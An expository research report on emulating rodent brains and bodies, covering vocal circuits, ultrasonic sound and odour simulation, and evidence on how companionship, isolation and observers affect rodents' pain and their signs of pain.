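Good simulated rat bodies already exist. *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues, 2019) describes one based on measurements of laboratory rats, and several current models build on it. A controller can drive 38 separate joint movements. The body senses its posture, balance, acceleration and the contact of its paws with the ground, and it sees through a 64-by-64-pixel camera on its head. It can't hear, smell or produce calls.

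Later teams have mostly improved how the body moves. In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) trained an artificial network to copy the movements of real rats. The network's activity predicted recordings from the rats' motor cortex and striatum better than the rats' own movements did, so it is useful for studying movement, but it is not an emulated brain.

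In November, Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues (2026) described a more biologically realistic controller in *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion*. They modelled it on the spinal circuits for walking, including particular types of neuron, and it learned to walk, trot and bound without copying recordings. Its body has the same kinds of senses as the 2019 body, with touch only on the paws. The team lists grooming among the behaviours that would need further circuits.

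A third system, SCAMPER, appeared in October in *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026). It learned from one hour of recordings of a rat in an open arena. Its developers say it is effectively blind and deaf, although it has a simple substitute for smell.

None of these rats could squeak if something hurt it, even if a simulated larynx were added, because none has the neurons that start a call. The largest detailed simulation of mouse tissue doesn't have them either, since it covers only the cortex.

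### The neurons that start a call

The periaqueductal gray, a region of the midbrain, controls whether an animal calls. Tschida et al. (2019), in *A Specialized Neural Circuit Gates Social Vocalizations in the Mouse*, found a group of neurons there whose activity is necessary and sufficient for ultrasonic calls. Xiao, Michael and Mooney (2023), in *Nested circuits mediate the decision to vocalize*, describe these neurons as a gate that both sexes need in order to call. Input from the preoptic area of the hypothalamus opens the gate, and input from neurons on the border between the central and medial parts of the amygdala closes it. *Circuit and synaptic organization of forebrain-to-midbrain pathways that promote and suppress vocalization* reports that stimulating preoptic neurons with light made mice call even without another mouse to prompt them.

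An emulation without the midbrain gate would make no ultrasonic calls. If it had the gate but lacked the inputs from the hypothalamus and amygdala, it might call, but how much it called probably wouldn't depend on who was nearby. Studying audience effects therefore requires those inputs.

Squeaks of pain and ultrasonic calls depend on partly different pathways in the brain. *Brainstem control of vocalization and its coordination with respiration* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which blocking the path from the periaqueductal gray to the brainstem stopped ultrasonic calls but not squeaks of pain. An emulated mouse could therefore make normal ultrasonic calls to a female but be unable to squeak when hurt, or the reverse.

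The two routes come together lower in the brainstem, in a cluster of neurons called the nucleus retroambiguus. Park and colleagues labelled the neurons there that were active when male mice called to females, then used a toxin to stop those neurons from passing on signals. All six treated males were mute with females. They were also silent when the team pinched their tails or gave them foot shocks, though they still tried to escape the shocks. Stimulating the midbrain no longer made treated mice call.

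Apart from their silence, these mice seemed to respond normally to a painful stimulus, but someone who only listened would have missed it. A silent emulation would present the same problem.

Veerakumar, Head and Krasnow (2023), in *A brainstem circuit for phonation and volume control in mice*, found about 160 neurons in the same cluster that share a chemical marker. After about 90% of them were killed, males almost stopped calling to females, although they spent as much time with them as before. A mouse's brain has about 70 million neurons, so an emulated mouse could be accurate almost everywhere and still make almost no calls because of errors in these 160.

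### Calls have to fit between breaths

Rodents call while breathing out. When Park and colleagues stimulated the retroambiguus neurons with light, the vocal cords closed and the mouse called about 39 milliseconds later. Longer pulses produced longer calls up to a point, but two seconds of continuous stimulation produced a series of calls with normal breaths between them. This happened because the neurons that drive inhalation also inhibit the ones that close the vocal cords. When the team removed much of this inhibition, calling and breathing were no longer properly coordinated.

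An emulation needs a breathing rhythm even if its lungs are not simulated in detail. Without one, a two-second command to call would produce one long call where a living mouse makes several short ones. Researchers comparing call counts with those of living mice would conclude that the emulation was unusually quiet. Breathing also affects pitch, as MacDonald, Hebling and colleagues (2024) report in *The breath shape controls intonation of mouse vocalizations*.

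### The larynx as a whistle

Mice make squeaks and ultrasonic calls in different ways. Keesom, Leuner and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sound*, explain that a squeak comes from vibrating vocal folds, as human speech does. Its lowest frequency is 3 to 4 kHz, with overtones extending much higher. An ultrasonic call is a whistle, so a simulated larynx that can produce one of these sounds may not be able to produce the other.

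*Aerodynamics and motor control of ultrasonic vocalizations for social communication* (Håkansson, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) explains how rats' ultrasonic whistles form. The researchers blew air through ten larynges removed from dead rats, and all ten whistled, at 25 to 61 kHz, when the vocal folds were closed. Air escapes through a small gap behind the folds and forms a jet, which hits the inner wall of the larynx less than a millimetre away. In one simulated larynx the jet moved at 36.5 metres a second, about a tenth of the speed of sound. Disturbances travel down the jet, sound waves travel back up it, and the two reinforce each other at particular frequencies.

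The pitch depends on how fast the jet moves and how far it travels. Breathing muscles control the jet's speed by changing the air pressure. A muscle in the larynx, the cricothyroid, lengthens the jet's path and lowers the pitch. Other muscles open and close the folds, which mostly starts and stops the sound. An earlier study, *Laryngeal airway reconstruction*, had argued that the jet strikes a small ridge instead of the wall. Håkansson and colleagues tested this by filling the pouch beside the ridge with a tiny aluminium ball, and six of seven rat larynges still whistled.

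The team also built a model that reproduces the main types of rat call, including calls at 22 and 50 kHz, from muscle activity and air pressure. This is most of what an emulated rat would need for a voice, but the link from the brain is missing because nobody has yet modelled how the firing of motor neurons produces force in these muscles. Ultrasonic calls depend on this link. *Laryngeal airway reconstruction* cites experiments in which cutting the nerves to the larynx abolished them.

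Small errors in anatomy could also change what a call appears to mean. In Håkansson and colleagues' model, changing the jet's path by 0.18 millimetres shifts the pitch by as much as 10 kHz. A shift that large could move a 28 kHz alarm call to 38 kHz, in the band researchers associate with play and friendly contact. The risk is greater if builders combine one rat's brain with another rat's larynx, as they might when pooling data from many animals.

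### Moving the sound across the cage

Ultrasound is awkward to simulate because it changes fast. A digital recording needs at least two samples per cycle, so a call at 100 kHz needs at least 200,000 samples a second. SCAMPER's physics advances in steps of 2 milliseconds, or 500 steps a second, so each step would have to carry at least 400 sound samples.

The program doesn't have to update the body as often as the sound wave, though. According to Håkansson and colleagues, the larynx muscles act at least 100 times more slowly than the sound pressure changes, so a program could update the muscles every millisecond or two and calculate the wave separately.

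The most complete method is to simulate the air itself, divided into small cells. A common rule is to use ten cells per wavelength. At 50 kHz the wavelength is about 7 millimetres, so each cell is about 0.7 millimetres across. A 40 by 15.5 by 24 centimetre cage then needs about 46 million cells. The usual calculation has to update each cell roughly 870,000 times per simulated second to remain stable, or about 40 trillion updates in total. A processor doing ten billion updates a second would take over an hour to simulate that second.

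The computation needed to simulate a call's sound waves rises with the fourth power of the frequency, because higher frequencies need smaller grid cells in all three dimensions and shorter time steps. Compared with a 50 kHz call, a 100 kHz call would take 16 times as much computation and a 22 kHz alarm call about a twenty-seventh as much.

A method that takes less computation treats sound as travelling in straight lines and bouncing off the walls. An empty rectangular cage has 231 paths from the caller to a given point if the program follows up to five bounces, and each path only delays and weakens the sound. The method works well for walls, which are much larger than the wavelength. It is less accurate for cage bars, a water spout or the listener's own ears, because sound bends around objects of about its own wavelength or smaller.

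The option that takes the least computation is to simulate no sound at all. When one animal calls, the program sends the other's auditory nerve a coded event giving the type of call and its onset, length and loudness. A real ear also leaves out part of the sound wave. It passes on which part of the cochlea is vibrating, which depends on pitch, and how strongly, but not the individual cycles of an ultrasonic wave, because nerve fibres can't fire 50,000 times a second. The builders still have to translate the event into activity in the right fibres for the listener to hear the call.

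The main weakness of coded events is that someone has to list the call types. If an emulated rat made a call that was not on the list, the program would drop it or turn it into something else. Squeaks are a particular problem. Keesom and colleagues report that females in heat make squeaks with longer irregular stretches, but nobody has tested whether males respond to the difference. A code that left out this irregularity would in effect assume that males don't respond to it.

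| Method | Work for one second of sound at 50 kHz | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating the air | About 40 trillion cell updates | Little, if the cage, bedding and bodies are accurate |
| Straight paths | 231 paths to each ear, for up to five bounces in an empty cage | Bending around small objects |
| Pitch and loudness every millisecond | 2,000 numbers | Echoes, direction and the rough texture of squeaks |
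| Coded events | Four numbers for each call | Any variation that the code does not describe |

For ultrasonic calls between two animals in one cage, the third method seems the best compromise. It needs only slightly more computation than coded events, and nobody has to decide in advance what each call means. Sound crosses a 40-centimetre cage in about 1.2 milliseconds, so ignoring the delay does little harm unless the listener has to find the caller, which would require separate signals for its two ears.

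### Smells need a body

An emulated brain could produce the command for a call, but not the smell of an injured animal, which comes from the metabolism and immune system. Zhang and colleagues found airborne compounds in the bedding of mice with inflamed paws. Those compounds came from the animals' bodies, and a model of the nervous system has no inflamed tissue or urine, so its builders would have to specify the odour themselves.

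Simulating how an odour spreads around a cage takes little computing. A grid of cells one centimetre across would divide the cage into about 15,000 cells, and a program could update them ten times a second with far less work than sound needs. The program would have to include air currents, because an odour that spread only by diffusion would take a couple of hours to cross the cage. It would also have to track the bedding, because dirty bedding can make mice hypersensitive even after the mice that soiled it are gone.

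SCAMPER's version of smell is simpler still. Each piece of food has a "scent" that is strongest at its centre and fades smoothly with distance. The program gives the rat the local gradient, which shows the direction in which the scent gets stronger. A living rat has to work this out by sniffing in different places. The gradient also does not show what the smell is, so a rat with this sense could find a cage mate but could not smell that it was ill.

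An emulated bystander needs receptors to recognise an odour. A mouse has about a thousand types of odour receptor, and researchers don't know what many of them respond to. No one has shown which compounds from a hurt mouse make its neighbours hypersensitive, either. The builders would therefore have to guess which compounds to release, how much of each, and which receptors should respond. They could avoid some guessing by recording how a living mouse's olfactory neurons respond to real bedding and giving the emulated bystander those responses as input.

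Even then, if the program released the odour whenever it registered a paw injury, a bystander that became hypersensitive would show only that the program had registered an injury, which the builders already knew. If they gave the injured animal a painkiller, they would also have to decide whether the odour should fade, and that decision would determine the result. The bystander's response would provide independent evidence only if the odour depended on what the injured animal's nervous system did, for example through stress hormones. This requires a model of the body's chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues also count hormones and other signalling molecules among the inputs that an embodied brain needs.

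Leaving out smell would also affect calls. Brudzynski reports that rats make more 50 kHz calls when they find more fresh scent traces of other rats, so a rat in an odourless cage might be quiet just because it can't smell any. Smell also changes how listeners react. In experiments that Keesom and colleagues review, male mice approached recorded squeaks when they could smell female urine, but avoided the same kind of sound when they could smell a predator.

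### What scratching requires

A monkey's scream is easier to simulate than a rat's whistle because it is lower in pitch. The other primate signs are difficult because they depend on the body. To scratch, a macaque needs a hand that can reach most of its body and skin that can feel the hand's touch.

Simulated reaching is the more advanced of the two. *Massively Parallel Imitation Learning of Mouse Forelimb Musculoskeletal Reaching Dynamics* (2025) describes a simulated mouse forelimb that learned to imitate recorded reaches, with joint angles close to the real ones. A monkey's arm and fingers would be harder to control, but the problem is similar.

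The virtual rats mostly lack skin and feel contact only at the ends of their limbs, so a rat that scratched its flank would feel the scratch in its paw but not in its side. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), a system that trains rat, fly and worm bodies to copy real movements, uses simplified models to save computing time. Its developers considered this harmless because their tasks involve contact only at the ends of the limbs and avoid collisions between parts of the body. Scratching, grooming and self-biting all involve such collisions.

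Anxious scratching may not begin with an itch, so a macaque with no feeling in its skin might still start to scratch. But it would not feel the scratching, which could change when it stopped. The lack of feeling would matter even more for self-injury. If monkeys bite themselves because the bite brings relief, as Novak and Meyer suggest, a monkey that couldn't feel the bite would have no reason to repeat it.

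A simulated body can also groom without being itchy or anxious. SCAMPER's training recordings include grooming, and the system can generate random movements that resemble them. Any grooming it produced this way would reflect how often one rat groomed during one hour.

### Reading the call from the neurons

Researchers could avoid much of this work by reading the command to call directly from the emulated neurons, without simulating air, sound or a listener. *The Medullary Audio–Vocal Network in the Toad Bombina orientalis* describes similar recordings from living toad brains removed from the body. When researchers stimulated the nerve from the ear, the nerves that normally drive the mouth and larynx fired in the sequence a toad uses to breathe and call.

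In an emulated mouse, activity in the midbrain neurons would show whether the animal was about to make an ultrasonic call, even if its larynx didn't work. Activity further down, in the nucleus retroambiguus, would also show when the call starts, how long it lasts and how loud it is. When Veerakumar and colleagues stimulated the 160 neurons they studied more strongly, the calls got louder, but their pitch did not change consistently within either the audible or the ultrasonic range.

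Activity in the same region could help to distinguish squeaks from ultrasonic calls. Ziobro, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Production of Mouse Ultrasonic Vocalizations and Distress Calls*, labelled the neurons that were active when female mice made one kind of call, then checked which neurons were active in a later session. The two kinds of call used largely separate groups of neurons. But the squeaks came from females during courtship, not from injured mice. The method also adds up activity over a whole session, so it doesn't show whether the neurons' activity could identify a single call. Researchers could check this in an emulation by recording every spike.

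Pitch, which separates alarm calls from friendly ones in rats, is harder to recover. It would have to be calculated from the firing of the motor neurons that drive the larynx and breathing muscles, using a model like Håkansson and colleagues'. Until someone can calculate muscle force from that firing, the length of a call could serve as a rough guide to whether it is an alarm, since calls of 300 milliseconds or more at 22 kHz are alarms. Many combinations of muscle force and air pressure produce the same pitch, so reading the neurons could reveal different commands behind calls that sound alike in a recording.

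This method could show whether the rat at the start of the report was silent because of a fault in its simulated body. That would be the case if its neurons were sending commands to call. If they were not, the rat could still be in pain but have nobody to call to, or the fault could lie further up in the brain.

A command to call isn't proof of pain or any other feeling. Veerakumar and colleagues' mice called under anaesthetic when light activated neurons in the nucleus retroambiguus. Activity there is therefore evidence that an animal is calling, but finding out why requires looking at what activated those neurons.

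Reading the command also can't replace the effects of the sound itself. An emulated animal without simulated hearing hears neither its own voice nor any reply. The missing replies probably matter more, because rodents don't need to hear themselves to develop their calls, which are largely innate. Replies can change calling within seconds. In a playback experiment that Keesom and colleagues describe, male mice called less while they heard a female's squeaks and quickly resumed during the pauses. Rats also answer each other's contact calls. An emulated rat's first call might therefore be realistic even if no other animal hears it, but the rest of the exchange would not be.

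What has to be simulated depends on the call. A squeak after a pinch ends before another animal could answer it, so researchers could detect it from the neural activity of an animal emulated alone. For calls that keep companions in touch, they would need to give the animal hearing and something that answers its calls.

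## How does living alone change an animal's pain and the signs of it?

An animal living alone may be in more pain than one with companions, because it has no companion to ease the pain. Isolation may also distress it, whether or not it is in pain, and it may give fewer of the signs that animals direct at each other. These effects can mask one another. For example, a lone rat might be in more pain than a rat with a cage mate but call no more often, because no other rat is there to hear it.

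### Does a companion ease pain?

*The Social Modulation of Pain*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which female mice could approach another mouse that was writhing in pain. The hurt mouse writhed less when a cage mate came close, but not when a stranger did. In another experiment, mice became less sensitive to pain when they interacted with siblings, but not with strangers. The review suggests that the brain's own opioids and oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonds, play a part.

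The companion may not have caused the relief. Le Moëne and Larsson (2024), in *Social Avoidance of Mice in Pain in Naturalistic Conditions*, point out that only the healthy mouse was free to move in the writhing experiment, so it may have stayed away from the mice that writhed most. The difference between cage mates and strangers doesn't rule this out, because mice become hypersensitive around a writhing cage mate but usually not around a writhing stranger, and so have more reason to avoid a cage mate in pain.

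The mere presence of another mouse may not help. In *A Trouble Shared Is a Trouble Halved*, male mice with formalin in a paw licked it as much beside an unhurt partner as they did alone. But the partner was probably not much comfort, because the researchers had let each pair fight for ten minutes a day until one mouse dominated the other, and wire mesh kept them apart during the test.

Separating mice with a grid also seems to affect their recovery from surgery. *Impact of 'living apart together' on postoperative recovery of mice* (Van Loo, Kuin and Sommer, 2007) compared female mice that lived together, alone, or in a shared cage with a grid between them. Judging by heart rate and behaviour, abdominal surgery affected the mice that lived together less than those that lived alone. The mice with a neighbour behind a grid did not benefit, and had higher heart rates than both other groups. Heart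 rate rises with stress as well as pain, so the comparison doesn't show whether company reduced pain or stress. *Housing environment influences the need for pain relief during post-operative recovery* (Pham, Hagman and colleagues, 2010) also concluded that housing affects how much pain relief mice need after an operation.

The best evidence against an effect of housing comes from Pitzer, Kuner and Tappe-Theodor (2016), in *Voluntary and evoked behavioral correlates in inflammatory pain conditions*. They kept male mice alone or in threes for two weeks and then injected complete Freund's adjuvant into one hind paw. The two groups developed similar limps and similar sensitivity to heat and von Frey filaments in the injected paw, and the sensitivity lasted about equally long.

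The design may have hidden an effect, though. Each test included only six inflamed mice per type of housing, and the inflamed mice in threes lived with other inflamed mice. A hurt companion can make a mouse more sensitive, so contagion could have cancelled out any buffering from company. Inflamed mice that lived alone did weigh less than their controls a day after the injection, and they did not gain weight over the following days. Inflamed mice that lived in groups gained weight as their controls did. Living alone may slow recovery without changing how readily a mouse pulls its paw away.

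### When the healthy mice can leave

Most experiments on buffering confine two mice in a small space. Le Moëne and Larsson instead put groups of five, four females and a male, in an enclosure with an open area, a dark burrow, nest boxes and tunnels. After five days, they injected two mice in each group with formalin in the nape of the neck and the other three with salt water. They chose the neck because a sore paw could have hindered walking. They also put a drop of formalin on the necks of the other three, so that all five smelled of it.

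The hurt mice in the enclosure scratched their backs about 30 times every five minutes, while mice given the same injection and kept alone in a small plastic box scratched about 48 times. This is consistent with social buffering, but the enclosure also offered space, nesting material and things to explore, and the researchers think that these helped too. They didn't test mice living alone in the large enclosure, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from company and how much from the surroundings. Similarly, if an emulated mouse alone in a bare simulated cage scratched a great deal, it might need a companion, a better cage or both.

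Unlike tests on pairs, the experiment let the healthy mice choose how much contact to have. They exchanged less sniffing with the hurt mice than with each other. Le Moëne and Larsson call this avoidance and suggest that healthy mice keep their distance because being near a mouse in pain is unpleasant. But the hurt mice may simply have withdrawn, since they also approached others less, and healthy mice fled from them less often than from one another. Grooming and resting in contact did not decline, so the hurt mice still had some company.

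Among 16 hurt mice, those that received more friendly contact scratched less. As with the writhing result, contact may ease pain, or mice in worse pain may get less contact. Either way, we can't assume that an animal benefits from company just because it shares a cage.

### Shut out, or simply alone?

In *Social Exclusion Amplifies Behavioral Responses to Physical Pain via Insular Neuromodulation*, Jia, Tran and colleagues (2025) tested whether a bad social experience makes later pain worse. They taught groups of four male cage mates that a tone meant chocolate milkshake, and limited the mice's food so that they wanted it. One mouse then spent an hour behind a glass wall that switched from opaque to transparent 60 times. Each time, the mouse saw its three cage mates get milkshake that it couldn't reach. In one comparison condition, it saw a single cage mate get the milkshake, and in another,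 the milkshake arrived with no other mouse there.

Afterwards, the team put each mouse on a 54°C plate for a minute. Paw licking increased more from each mouse's earlier score in mice that had watched three cage mates than in mice that had seen only the milkshake. Mice that had watched one cage mate fell in between. Among the excluded mice, those that spent more time facing or climbing the glass also jumped sooner on the hot plate and licked more after a formalin injection.

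The researchers then looked for the cause in the anterior insula, a cortical region involved in the emotional side of pain. They found no evidence that exclusion acted through neurons that also respond to a pinprick. The overlap between neurons excited by the social scene and by the pinprick was no greater after exclusion than in the comparison conditions. But the pattern of activity across many neurons did change, and after a mouse had watched one or three cage mates, a classifier could no longer distinguish the response to a pinprick from responses to other stimuli.

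Oxytocin may be part of the explanation. A fluorescent sensor in the insula detected more oxytocin signalling when the excluded mouse was ignoring the glass than when it was attending to the group, a difference that did not appear in the other two conditions. Blocking oxytocin receptors in the insula before the exclusion made the mice lick their paws more on the hot plate, though they spent no more time at the glass. Jia and colleagues conclude that oxytocin protects mice against the extra pain that follows exclusion, but they describe this test only in excluded mice. Oxytocin in the insula also reduces responses to pain in other circumstances, so the blocker might have increased licking even in mice that had not been excluded.

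The mice that saw only milkshake are the most useful comparison for an animal that lives alone. They could see no other mouse, yet they reacted less to the heat than the mice that could see their companions. The experiment therefore shows the effect of seeing others out of reach, perhaps especially when those others are eating, rather than of solitude. Van Loo and colleagues' mice with a neighbour behind a grid fit this pattern. An emulated mouse that could see other mice but never reach them might be worse off than one with no other mice in its world.

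Living alone has, in itself, only a small effect on laboratory mice. *Laboratory conditions matter*, a recent study at four laboratories, compared mice of both sexes that lived alone or in groups of four. The researchers measured stress hormones in droppings, nest building, burrowing, anxiety and wounds, among other things. Housing made little difference, but results differed substantially between laboratories. Living in a group can also be harmful, because male mice in groups often fight. A mouse alone in its cage may still smell and hear mice in other cages, but an emulated mouse could not unless someone simulated them. The evidence that isolation is harmful is much stronger for macaques, which are more likely to injure themselves when they live alone.

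### Do prey animals hide their pain?

People who work with laboratory animals often hear that prey species such as mice and rabbits hide their pain because predators target animals that look weak, including those that limp or cry out. If this is true, an animal that believes it is alone should show more signs of pain than one that knows something is watching.

When researchers fail to find a sign of pain, they often suggest that the animals are hiding it. In *Hypolocomotion, asymmetrically directed behaviors (licking, lifting, flinching, and shaking)*, mice with nerve injuries showed none of the spontaneous signs of pain that the researchers measured. The paper notes that mice have obvious reasons to hide weakness from predators and even from other mice, but it did not test whether they do. It also suggests that the injuries may cause no spontaneous pain in mice, or that the researchers may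 have measured the wrong behaviours.

The same paper notes that formalin and bee venom produce obvious signs of pain in mice, so if mice hide pain, they don't hide all of it. Perhaps they can hide a dull ache but not a sharp pain. But unless someone can predict which pains an animal will hide, the claim that mice hide pain fits any result.

*Postoperative pain behaviours in rabbits following orthopaedic surgery* provides a more direct test, comparing rabbits' behaviour with and without a familiar woman watching. After surgery, the rabbits flinched less, licked the wound less and held up the injured leg less when she was there. The researchers concluded that the rabbits were masking their pain. But her presence had also made them move and explore less before surgery, so they may have been doing less of everything out of wariness rather than hiding pain specifically. In either case, a carer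 watching them in person could miss the pain.

Some mice in pain retreat to shelter even when they are alone. In *Pain-Associated Tube Isolation Behaviors of Mice in Nonsocial and Social Contexts*, Morgan, Roberts Nouel and colleagues injected formalin into mice's paws and gave them plastic tubes to shelter in. When alone, the hurt mice spent more time in the tubes than mice injected with salt water, and preferred to lick their paws there. With two unhurt littermates present, males still retreated to the tubes, but females did so much less. If the mice were hiding their pain from others, both sexes should have retreated more in company, so they may retreat because shelter feels safer when they are injured.

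Carbone (2020) argues in *Do "Prey Species" Hide Their Pain?* that if people are best at recognising pain in dogs, it is because dogs and people can come to trust each other and people put time and effort into working out when a dog hurts, not because dogs are predators. Few laboratories can do the same for hundreds of mice. Carbone therefore advises ethics committees to be sceptical when researchers say their mice "appear" free of pain, and to ask for thorough pain assessments in pilot work.

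This explanation is more convincing than a general instinct to hide pain, and people can act on it. The rabbit study suggests that they should also watch without being in the room. This is easy with an emulated animal, because its keepers can record everything it does without appearing in its world, so if it shows no sign of pain, it can't be hiding the pain from them.

### A cage with no experimenter

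A person in the room can also frighten an animal into showing less pain. Scientific American's *Male researchers stress out rodents* describes experiments by Jeffrey Mogil's team at McGill University, which injected mice and rats in the ankle and scored their facial expressions. The animals showed about 40% less pain when a man stayed in the room than when a woman did. A T-shirt a man had worn the night before had the same effect, as did chemicals from armpits. Other male animals nearby, including cats, dogs and guinea pigs, also caused stress, but male cage mates did not.

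According to McGill University's *The scent of a man* (2014), men stressed the mice as much as 15 minutes of restraint in a tube did. Severe stress can temporarily suppress pain, so the mice were probably in less pain, not just hiding it. The team's older records support this, because mice tested by men had also been less sensitive to hot water, a measure that doesn't depend on facial expression.

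Mogil suggested that a man could solve the problem by sitting with the animals before the test, because the effect wears off. But in a later study, *Sex-specific stress and biobehavioral responses to human experimenters in rats*, the effect of a male experimenter did not diminish over time, and smell alone could not explain it. In another later study, *Remote automated delivery of mechanical stimuli coupled to brain recordings*, researchers touched and pricked mice's paws by remote control to compare tests with and without a person present. Male mice reacted more strongly when one of the researchers was there, and a woman had the larger effect. The safest conclusion is that people affect the results, in a direction that depends on the person and the animals.

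A simulated cage contains no experimenter unless someone adds one, which could make an accurate emulation look wrong. If a man's presence reduced a living mouse's pain score by 40%, an emulated mouse that reacted exactly as a living mouse does in an empty room would score about two thirds higher than living mice tested with a man present. Its builders might conclude that it was in unusual pain, or adjust the model until its score came down. They should compare it with living mice tested with nobody in the room.

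*Bridging the Translational Divide in Pain Research* reports that the first mouse tested from a cage pulls its tail away from a painful stimulus more slowly than cage mates tested later. A mouse emulated alone has no cage mates tested before it, so the fairest comparison is with living mice that were also tested first.

### Reared in company, or alone from the start

To judge from living animals, the effects of solitude on an emulation would probably depend on whether the animal ever had companions.

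If a rat lived with cage mates until someone scanned its brain, and the scan captured its memories, the emulation would begin as a rat that had just lost its companions. Living rats call for a while after such a loss, so it would be odd for an emulated rat to stay silent from the start. A living rat may get used to being alone, but an emulated one could do so only if its model allowed the brain to change with experience. Otherwise, it might keep reacting as if the separation had just happened for as long as the program ran. Each restart from the original scan would also repeat the separation.

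A rat simulated alone from birth would have no cage mates to miss, but it might develop abnormally, as the mice separated from their mothers and the macaques raised in a nursery did. Those animals had some contact with others, so they are only a rough guide to how a rat with none would develop.

Giving the rat a companion would therefore be a better test for pain if the rat had normal social experience. Such a rat might call more, or relax, when a familiar cage mate appeared. A rat that had never met another might be frightened, and we would learn little from its reaction about whether it had been in pain.

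### Why might an emulated rat be silent?

Suppose a rat emulated alone has an injured paw and makes no sound. Its keepers could investigate why by copying the emulation from a saved state and changing one thing at a time, since the results should differ depending on the cause of the silence. They could remove the injury, block the signals from the paw, give the equivalent of an anti-anxiety drug, or add a familiar companion with its own working nervous system.

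| Possible cause | What would separate it from the others |
|---|---|
| No voice | Stimulating the midbrain neurons that start calls produces no sound. |
| A missing sense | The rat can call when stimulated, but a companion's calls and smell change neither its brain activity nor its behaviour. |
| No pain | The injured rat eats, moves and chooses where to rest just as an uninjured copy does, and blocking the signals from its paw changes nothing. |
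| Pain that suppresses calling | The uninjured copy calls while alone. The injured rat also starts to call, still alone, once its keepers block the signals from its paw. |
| Distress at isolation | The uninjured copy is silent too, and an anti-anxiety drug makes it call while it is still alone. |
| No audience | The rat shows other signs of pain, and neither pain relief nor an anti-anxiety drug makes it call while alone. It calls when a familiar companion arrives, and calls more than an uninjured copy does in the same company. |

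Checking the voice and the senses first makes sense, because the other tests that rely on calls assume the rat can make them. Blocking the signals from the paw is better than simulating morphine, which can quieten a frightened rodent whether or not it is in pain.

A rat may be silent for more than one reason at once. If pain suppresses its calling and it also has no other rat to hear it, neither pain relief alone nor a companion alone will make it call. To detect this, its keepers would have to try the treatments together. Testing every combination of injury, pain relief and companionship takes eight conditions, or sixteen with the anti-anxiety drug.

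Two of the eight conditions involve an injured rat with no pain relief, which we should avoid under Sandberg's principle. The keepers could start with the four that involve no injury. If an uninjured emulated rat stays silent even with a familiar companion, in situations where living rats call, its silence after an injury is not evidence about pain, and the keepers have no reason to injure a copy to learn more.

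## Can a scripted companion take the place of a real one?

To find out whether a lone emulated rat is silent because it has no audience, its keepers need to give it a companion. A second emulated rat would be expensive and might suffer too. The alternative is a scripted companion, a simulated animal with no emulated nervous system. The simplest kind plays the same recorded sounds whatever the rat does. A rule-driven companion reacts in a few fixed ways, and a learned one imitates how real rats respond to each other.

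Experiments with loudspeakers and robots suggest that a scripted companion could get a rat to approach, investigate and sometimes call. It could probably also alarm the rat. There is much less evidence that it could comfort the rat. A scripted companion also couldn't catch pain from the rat, as a real cage mate can.

### What rats do when they hear a recording

Wöhr and Schwarting (2007), in *Ultrasonic Communication in Rats*, placed male rats one at a time on an eight-armed maze with a loudspeaker beyond the end of one arm. After 15 quiet minutes, each rat heard three one-minute recordings, ten minutes apart. During recordings of 50 kHz calls, young rats moved about more and spent more time in the three arms nearest the loudspeaker than in the three farthest away. Neither background noise nor equally loud 22 kHz calls attracted them.

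Adults approached the 50 kHz calls too, though less strongly. They responded about as well to artificial tones that had the pitch, length and timing of the calls but none of their warbling. This means that a simplified call may work as well as an accurate one in a simulation, and also that a rat may approach a sound without taking it for another rat.

No young rat called while 50 kHz calls or tones were playing, and only 8 of 36 adults did. An emulated rat that didn't answer a recorded call would therefore behave like most living rats.

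Rats can lose interest in calls from a loudspeaker after a single session. In *Contingent Social Interaction Does Not Prevent Habituation towards Playback*, Berz, Pasquini de Souza and colleagues (2022) played 50 kHz calls to 30 young male Wistar rats for five minutes and repeated the test a week later. The rats approached the loudspeaker in the first test, but in the second they entered the maze arms near it no more often than before the sound began, although they tended to enter the far arms less.

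The team suspected the rats had learned that the calls did not lead to company, so immediately after the first playback the team gave some of them ten minutes with an unfamiliar rat or with their own cage mates. These rats lost interest just as much as those left alone for the ten minutes. But the meetings took place in a different room, so the rats may not have connected them with the loudspeaker.

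The loss of interest depends on memory. Berz and colleagues report that giving rats a memory-impairing drug right after the first playback prevents it. It also depends on the strain, since Sprague Dawley rats do not show it. *Playback of 50-kHz ultrasonic vocalizations overcomes psychomotor deficits* reports a partial loss, in which rats still approached at the second playback, mostly in the first minute. An emulated rat restarted from a saved state would hear the recording for the first time on every run, so its keepers could repeat a short test without the rat losing interest. But they could not use the same recording to keep the rat company through a run lasting weeks.

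Alarm calls had a weaker effect. Wöhr and Schwarting's young rats moved less during 22 kHz calls than during 50 kHz calls, but no less than during background noise. The researchers suggest that the effect of an alarm call depends on the social setting and on whether the rat associates the call with something bad. Later work supports the second idea. The editorial *Recent Studies of Rat Ultrasonic Vocalizations* describes rats whose responses to playback changed after foot shocks. *Painful Experiences in Social Contexts Facilitate Sensitivity to Emotional Signals of Pain* reports that rats' reactions to still pictures of other rats in pain depended on whether they had experienced pain themselves. An emulated rat with no memory of danger might ignore an alarm call that would worry a rat that had one.

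It is unclear whether recorded calls change a rat's mood. Researchers test mood by teaching a rat that one place holds a treat and another holds something bitter, then timing how quickly it goes to a place in between. A rat that hurries there seems to expect a treat. Bierbaum, Mainzer and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing consistency and flexibility*, describe an earlier study in which 50 kHz calls made rats more optimistic than rats that heard no calls, and 22 kHz calls made them more pessimistic. In their own experiment, they played 50 kHz calls to 11 females and 22 kHz calls to 11 others, and found no significant difference in optimism or anxiety. But they had no group that heard neither call, and with so few rats they could easily have missed a modest difference.

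### Pain cries through a loudspeaker

Kasai and colleagues tested whether recorded cries can transmit pain. They played mice the ultrasonic part of the squeaks from a mouse with a clip on its tail, at 80 decibels for four hours. The six mice that heard the recording pulled away from lighter von Frey filaments one day and three days later, and were back to normal by day 7.

The recording also prolonged the effects of an injury. The team injected complete Freund's adjuvant into mice's paws and played the cries to some of them six days later. Mice that did not hear the cries had recovered by day 14 after the injection, while those that did were still hypersensitive on day 21. The painkiller loxoprofen worked less well in mice that had heard the cries.

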